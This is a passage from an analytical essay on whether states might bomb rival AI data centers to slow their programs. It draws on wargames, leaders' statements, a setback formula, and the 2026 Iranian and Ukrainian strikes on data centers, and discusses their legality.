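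Such reassurance would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest report that after DeepMind, a British company owned by Google, built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. American AI companies have since accepted military contracts, which makes it harder to believe that they are clearly separate from the government.

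### What people do in exercises

Exercises give some idea of how officials might react to a situation nobody has faced. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants discussed an imagined crisis as if they were advising the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser.

The scenario had two turns:

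1. American intelligence reported that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

The participants first had to decide whether to believe these claims. They also debated whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected one wanted more aggressive action and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Some worried mostly about falling behind China and wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Others worried more about AI safety and were prepared to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

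Predd and colleagues' main findings concern better intelligence, support for AI companies and relations with China, and none is a recommendation to attack. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. But the exercise is better evidence of what people argue about than of what a government would do. It was about American decisions, so it could not show how Chinese leaders would respond to them, and its two turns left little room for a crisis to escalate.

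*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reports that in another war game, states losing a simulated race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This seems to contradict the finding that war is more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, but it may reflect the rules of the game. If the designers assume that superintelligence gives the winner total control, losing players have little reason to wait. Players also know that choosing war in a game won't kill anyone.

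The paper also raises the possibility that China might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself. The race would have to be dangerously close for that, with both sides devoting nearly all their AI resources to it. A close race could weaken the motive for a strike while making accidents more likely.

### What American and Chinese leaders say

The American government often describes AI as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. The White House subtitled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and said the winner would gain economic and military benefits and the power to set global standards. In September 2026, Trump went further, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, but he also said that the United States was leading China and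 would continue to do so.

The first statement implies a large L, but the second suggests little need to attack now. A government that expects to stay ahead is in much the same position as Truman's before the Soviet test. His confidence did not last, and Trump's could also disappear if China suddenly caught up. The commission's proposal is even harder to interpret. It shows that an official American body took AGI seriously and wanted the United States to build it first, but not that the country would be ready to bomb a rival who might get there sooner.

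Chinese leaders have generally described AI in less dramatic terms. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he emphasized self-reliance and practical uses. That August his government adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly writes that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

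IAPS adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they keep doubting it, China has little reason to attack an American project based on those models. But if the doubters are wrong, China may recognize the threat late and have less time to choose a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that China will eventually notice what the United States is doing and might threaten war.

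In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American announcement of 25 September also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may reflect different views of what is at stake, or merely different political preferences.

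An incident channel could help if one country mistook an accident, or an AI system acting without orders, for a deliberate attack. It would do less to reduce the motive for a preventive strike. To reduce that motive, each government would need to be able to check what the other is building, or to trust its promises about how it will use the technology. Either would probably require talks, though talks did not prevent the bombing of Iran.

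Judging by their public statements, neither government seems to hold the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. American leaders expect to stay ahead, and Chinese leaders mostly don't expect a single decisive breakthrough. But public statements are limited evidence of what leaders think. Historians learned how seriously Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear plants largely from documents declassified decades later, and any similar discussions about AI would probably be secret now.

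## Could a strike set back an AI program as it set back a reactor?

A large data center has much in common with a reactor as a target. It is expensive, takes a long time to build, uses a conspicuous amount of electricity and cannot move. But an AI company uses its data centers to make model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Unlike the plutonium a reactor makes, weights can be copied, and whoever has a copy can run the model on other chips. Bombing could therefore slow a rival's AI program, probably by months and perhaps by a few years, but stopping it for good would be much harder.

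The table compares a reactor like Osirak or al-Kibar, an enrichment program like Iran's, and an AI program like those of the leading American and Chinese companies.

| | Reactor | Enrichment program | Leading AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint facility | The reactor | Sometimes an earlier step, such as conversion to gas | No single data center; chip factories come closest |
| Visibility | Large building with a clear purpose once identified | Small halls, possibly underground | Large buildings, but outsiders can't see their use |
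| Recognizable danger point | Startup | Enrichment level and size of the stockpile | None that governments agree on |
| What survives a strike | Staff, perhaps some fuel | Enriched uranium, spare centrifuges, staff | Weights, code, methods, staff, undamaged chips |
| Reconstitution | Years, usually with foreign help | Months to years | Months to years, sooner if other users give up their chips |
| Civilian use | Research at Osirak, none known at al-Kibar | Possible fuel for power plants | Banking, medicine, transport and much else |
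| Power to retaliate | Weak in 1981 and 2007 | Missiles, control of a shipping route | Nuclear weapons |

### What a strike would leave behind

Several American companies train leading models in different places, so American AI does not depend on one site as Iraq's plutonium plans depended on Osirak. A single company can depend more heavily on one site. According to The Intercept, Anthropic built its model Claude partly with 500,000 chips at one Amazon data center in Indiana. Losing a site of that size would hurt Anthropic badly, but its American competitors would continue, so a government that feared the United States as a whole would gain little from the strike.

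The few factories that make advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, are closer to a chokepoint because new data centers everywhere depend on them. But, as with Iran's conversion plant at Isfahan, losing them would not affect what they had already produced, so chips already in data centers would keep working. The attacker would probably lose its own supply of AI chips too, along with chips for cars, phones and weapons.

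Iran's surviving uranium is the nearest nuclear equivalent to model weights, because most of the work has already gone into both. Weights are far easier to preserve. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Companies also save partly trained versions so that a fault doesn't wipe out the whole run. If they keep those copies elsewhere, an attack during training would destroy the chips but only a little of the progress.

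An AI company has to keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere if they are to survive a strike, but each copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. A rival that stole the weights of a leading model would save itself years of work. A company that worries more about spies than about bombs will therefore want only a few copies, kept in a few secure places.

Surviving weights are also less useful without chips to run them on. If a company loses 90% of its chips, it can run only a tenth as many copies of its model at once. That loss matters much more if the danger comes from millions of AI workers doing research or designing weapons than if a few copies are enough to do the harm.

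Knowledge would also survive. In Iran, the deaths of experienced weapon designers may have caused more lasting damage than the loss of some buildings. The equivalent knowledge in AI is spread over thousands of people who work at competing companies and often change employers, and researchers have published many of the basic methods.

### Seeing the building but not the project

Satellites can easily find the largest data centers. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes a proposed forty-thousand-acre campus in Utah and an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas (one gigawatt is enough to power a city).

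It is harder to tell what work a data center is doing, because the same building can train a new model, answer customers' questions or store a bank's records. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or reveal where they keep each client's data, and that they can move work from one region to another. Photographs from inside al-Kibar more or less settled what that building was for, but an attacker considering a data center would still have to find out whether the feared project was there and whether it would remain there.

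Critics of MAIM have stressed that AI development has no recognizable danger point, which also makes a strike hard to time. Israel could destroy Osirak before startup, knowing that the reactor had made no plutonium. An early strike on an AI program would miss most of the chips that will matter, because nobody has built them yet. If a country's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, what it has today will be 40% of its total in one year and 16% in two. A late strike would destroy more of the relevant chips, but by then the dangerous model might already exist, with copies in several places.

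### How much time could a strike buy?

Suppose a country's AI computing power grows by a factor g each year and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If the rest keeps growing at the old rate, the country regains its previous level after

ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g) years

and from then on it stays that far behind its original schedule. In their 2025 paper on AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019. With g = 2.5, losing half costs 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, gave a faster figure in early 2026, of roughly 3.3 a year for the world's total stock of AI chips since 2022. Faster growth makes the setback shorter.

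| Share of computing power lost | Setback with g = 2.5 | Setback with g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 23 months |

These figures depend above all on the assumption that computing power grows at the same rate after an attack as before, so that a country left with half its chips also adds half as many new ones as it had planned. It might rebuild much faster. Suppose it had 100 units of computing power, expected to have 250 a year later, and lost 50 in an attack. Under the formula, it would have 125 after a year. But if the chip factories are unharmed and the 150 units on order still arrive, it would have 200, putting it about three months behind schedule instead of nine. After another year, it would be only about one month behind. Even if it lost 90% of its computing power, it would be about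 six months behind after one year and two months behind after two.

The country's computing power might also grow more slowly after a strike. Investors could refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy might bomb, or the country might be unable to buy replacement chips. If it lost half its computing power and the rest grew by a factor of 1.5 over the next year, it would have 75 units instead of 250 and be about 16 months behind.

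The formula also treats all of a country's chips as one stock, although a government could take chips from other users. If the leading AI project uses a fifth of the country's chips and an attack destroys half of the country's chips, the government could restore the project's original number by giving it 40% of those that remain. It could do the same after any loss of up to 80%. Ordinary customers would have slower services or lose them, and chips in scattered buildings are harder to combine for one large training run. But a country under attack would probably accept a lot of inconvenience, and after a strike a government that had left AI to companies might concentrate its own efforts on it.

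Computing power is only one source of progress in AI. Researchers also find ways to get the same result from fewer chips, and bombs do not erase what they have learned. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that this is worth a lead of about one or two years. Losing 90% of one's chips is also a tenfold change, and by the formula it sets computing power back two and a half years. If the essay's estimate is right, the setback in AI itself is between 40% and 80% as long. Losing half the chips would then set AI back about four to seven months.

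That delay roughly equals the gap between the leading countries. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If China destroyed half of American computing power, it would therefore do little more than draw level, and only if the United States left China's data centers alone. An American attack on the same scale might extend the lead from seven months to about a year. Either government would be risking nuclear war for a change that a good or bad year of research could also bring about.

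Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the gain smaller still. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that they were about three months behind the best models on average. A country that lost every copy of its own models could download one of these and continue from there, as long as it had enough chips. But these comparisons cover only released models. A company could have a much better model that it uses only internally, and a rival that suspected this would worry about a larger gap than the public figures show.

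### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. In Bahrain, a nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site. In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt leave open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or had a different target.

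AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). People in the UAE could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and AWS's facilities there were still not working normally eleven days later.

The attacks continued. An article from Georgia Tech cites reports that another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April. It also cites an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. Damage in April took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody had independently verified this claim.

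In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (a zone is a group of one or more data centers). Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved before the Bahrain region went down, because AWS had started advising them to in March. AWS gave no date for a full recovery but promised news about Bahrain in early 2027. The data centers thus proved easy to damage and slow to repair, but much of the work that customers did in them continued in other countries.

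Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. It is hard to see how a drone could identify anything of the kind. RUSI suggests three more plausible reasons:

- to make the Gulf states and American companies pay for the war, partly by scaring off investors
- to disrupt military computing, if there was any at these sites, and warn companies that work with the American military
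- to disturb daily life, so that people far from the fighting felt the war

The article from Georgia Tech adds that Iran may have hit the data centers simply because it could. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and the four that struck data centers were a small share of those that reached civilian targets, including airports and hotels.

None of these reasons was to stop the United States from building more powerful AI, and there is no public evidence that a leading company was training its next model at any of these sites. Iran said the July attack was retaliation for the bombing by American aircraft of a nuclear power plant it was building at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to weigh the danger of starting a war, which is usually the largest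 part of C in the simple rule for striking. Its attacks show that large data centers are vulnerable in wartime, but they are poor evidence of whether a government at peace would bomb one to slow a rival's AI.

### Were the attacks legal?

The law of armed conflict, which applies to all sides once fighting has begun, allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilian objects. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

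Klonowska and Schmitt say that Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to meet these tests. The particular building must serve the military or be almost certain to do so later. An attacker must settle this question before it strikes and treat the building as civilian if in doubt, so Iran's stated reason is a bad one legally as well as practically. They think American forces probably did not rely on the Gulf sites for their most sensitive work, because the United States generally requires contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its bases, but no public information settles the matter. If the sites had no military use, and none was almost certain to follow, the attacks were illegal.

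Lawyers disagree about what Iran had to consider if the buildings served both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole of such a building as a military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside would not count against the attacker. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it does count, and that the attacker must call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under both views the attacker has to consider foreseeable injuries and deaths elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a system it needs, but not inconvenience, such as trouble reaching a bank account.

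Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take a stricter view and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if armed forces use it, since a bomb cannot single out the military servers. They apply the same reasoning to the United States and Israel, which they say bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March, but they think there is too little information to judge those attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt's more cautious conclusion seems easier to defend on the facts known so far, because it depends on a question about military use that outsiders cannot yet answer.

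A preventive strike on an AI program would face an extra legal obstacle. Both analyses cover how states may fight, not whether they may start a war, and international law usually does not accept prevention as a reason to start one. Even during a war, an attacker could not justify a strike simply by saying that a rival's AI might become dangerous. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, whether the Indiana site that helped train Claude had become a target because American forces reportedly used Claude in their war against Iran. He answered that a site may be targetable if it is currently training a model for military operations, and that past training is not what matters. By this standard, bombing AI companies in wartime becomes easier to justify as they work more closely with their armed forces.

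### Ukraine's strikes on Russian supercomputers

Attacks on data centers continued after Iran's. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks by 17 October 2026 and says that more have followed. Some of these attacks come closer than Iran's did to an attack on an AI program.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex within a few days, then one owned by the bank Sberbank and one that serves the social network VKontakte. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers. The Yandex sites held all three of the company's working supercomputers, and the Sberbank site, still under construction, is due to receive Russia's largest supercomputer in 2027. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, says the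 attacks appeared to target Russia's hopes of catching up in AI.

Ukraine says instead that it is responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026). Those attacks had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes that Yandex's site in Sasovo occupies part of a machine-tool factory that supplies the defense industry, and that nobody knows whether Ukraine meant to hit the data center or the factory. Wanting to slow Russian AI may have been one motive among several, and the attack on Sberbank's unfinished site looks the most like prevention. But Ukraine, like the attackers in the wartime raids on nuclear plants, had little to lose because it was already at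 war.

The damage is hard to judge from outside because neither Yandex nor Sberbank has disclosed what happened to its supercomputers. Sberbank said its systems were running normally. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relays an unconfirmed report that all three may be out of service. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) estimates that rebuilding Yandex's sites will take up to six months if there are no more attacks, while most of the experts in Boston 25 News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* expect it to take months, if not years.

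Russia may need longer to recover than the setback formula implies, because sanctions make it hard to replace the lost equipment. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, and Russian buyers can get such chips only at high prices and through intermediaries. Iraq was in a similar position after 1981, when France declined to rebuild Osirak. A strike causes the longest delay when the target country depends on foreign suppliers who are no longer willing or allowed to sell to it.

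The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the worldwide race, because Russia is so far behind. For the same reason, the attacks tell us little about the United States and China. The article cites a Russian university with ties to the Kremlin, which estimates that Russia is three to five years behind. Sberbank's own estimate is no more than nine months. If Russian institutions' estimates of their own country's lag differ by at least a factor of four, a foreign government would struggle to measure how long a strike had delayed a program.

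### Could a state deny a rival advanced AI?

Denying a rival advanced AI is a different goal from delaying its program, because denial requires a state to stop the rival from ever getting advanced AI, or at least from getting it while it would be dangerous.

People who think such a strike is feasible usually start from the concentration of chips and power. The Modern War Institute article warns that if a large share of economic activity comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, defense planners will have to work out how to protect them. Yandex lost three of its five data centers in less than a week. If a rival's most advanced work needs a campus of several gigawatts, and the rival has only a handful of them, an attacker has fairly few important targets.

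But striking a few dozen campuses would be a much larger operation than Israel's strike on one building in Syria. An attacker could not pass it off as a limited strike, and the target could not ignore it. Staying silent afterward, as Israel did in 2007, would not help much either, because customers notice within minutes when a major data center fails.

Growth makes the task harder. If a rival's computing power would otherwise multiply by 2.5 a year, the attacker would have to destroy 60% of it every year to keep it from growing. Research would continue, so the rival could still build better models with the same number of chips. Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that a strike would delay China's bomb by only four or five years. By the setback formula, even destroying 90% of a rival's chips would delay its AI program by only about half as long.

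Fear of further strikes might also slow an AI program, since owners do not like to build where they expect bombs. After the Iranian attacks, the UAE began reviewing its plans for the Stargate campus, where OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the capacity. By mid-September, more than a year after the announcement, nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The attacks may have lowered g in the formula as well as destroying part of the stock. However, OpenAI can build in other countries, so the attacks did not necessarily set back American AI. A government determined to continue could also pay for construction itself when private investors would not.

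Governments have also begun planning to protect data centers. Russia's digital ministry has recommended camouflage, shelters and underground sites, and Ukraine and the UAE are considering underground sites too. An investor quoted in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* put the cost of protection at 5% to 10% of a data center's price and the loss from a strike at 87%. If the protection always worked, paying 10% would be worthwhile once the chance of a successful strike exceeded about 11%. But protection will sometimes fail, and burying a campus that uses as much power as a city would cost far more than nets and shelters. Supporters of denial can fairly reply that digging and dispersal slow a program down, which is part of what they want.

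Reserving computing power abroad costs less than fortifying a data center with concrete. A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the Ukrainian company MiroHost on 23 September, but only about one in twenty of its customers suffered. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in *Scientific American* that the company had reserved computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Such reserves work better for websites than for training a leading AI model, which needs huge numbers of closely connected chips that few companies keep spare. An attacker would also have to bomb countries that were not part of the conflict to destroy the reserve.

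Nuclear weapons, usually the last objection raised against denial, do not make data centers untouchable. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit data centers deep inside Russia, which has thousands, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. But the two countries had already been fighting for more than four years, and Russia's survival did not depend on Yandex's supercomputers. American and Chinese data centers are mostly on home territory, which the Modern War Institute notes protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker that wanted to deny either country advanced AI would have to keep attacking, year after year, a program that the government might consider vital, which is a much bigger provocation than a few nights of drone strikes in an existing war.

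A delay of a few months could be enough for some states. A state might be close to a breakthrough, want time to work out how to control advanced AI, or hope to force its rival into negotiations. A single attack could serve any of these aims if the rival then stopped or agreed to talk. But Iraq responded to the loss of its reactor with a larger secret program, and a country that lost half its data centers could similarly put the rest under military control and hide them. The attacker would gain a few months, but it would know less about what its rival was building, and the rival would have less reason to be careful.

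A strike seems most likely to set back an AI program in a country that imports its chips, has few data centers and cannot retaliate. Iraq was in a similar position in 1981. But such a country is very unlikely to build the most advanced AI first, so its rivals would have little reason to attack it.
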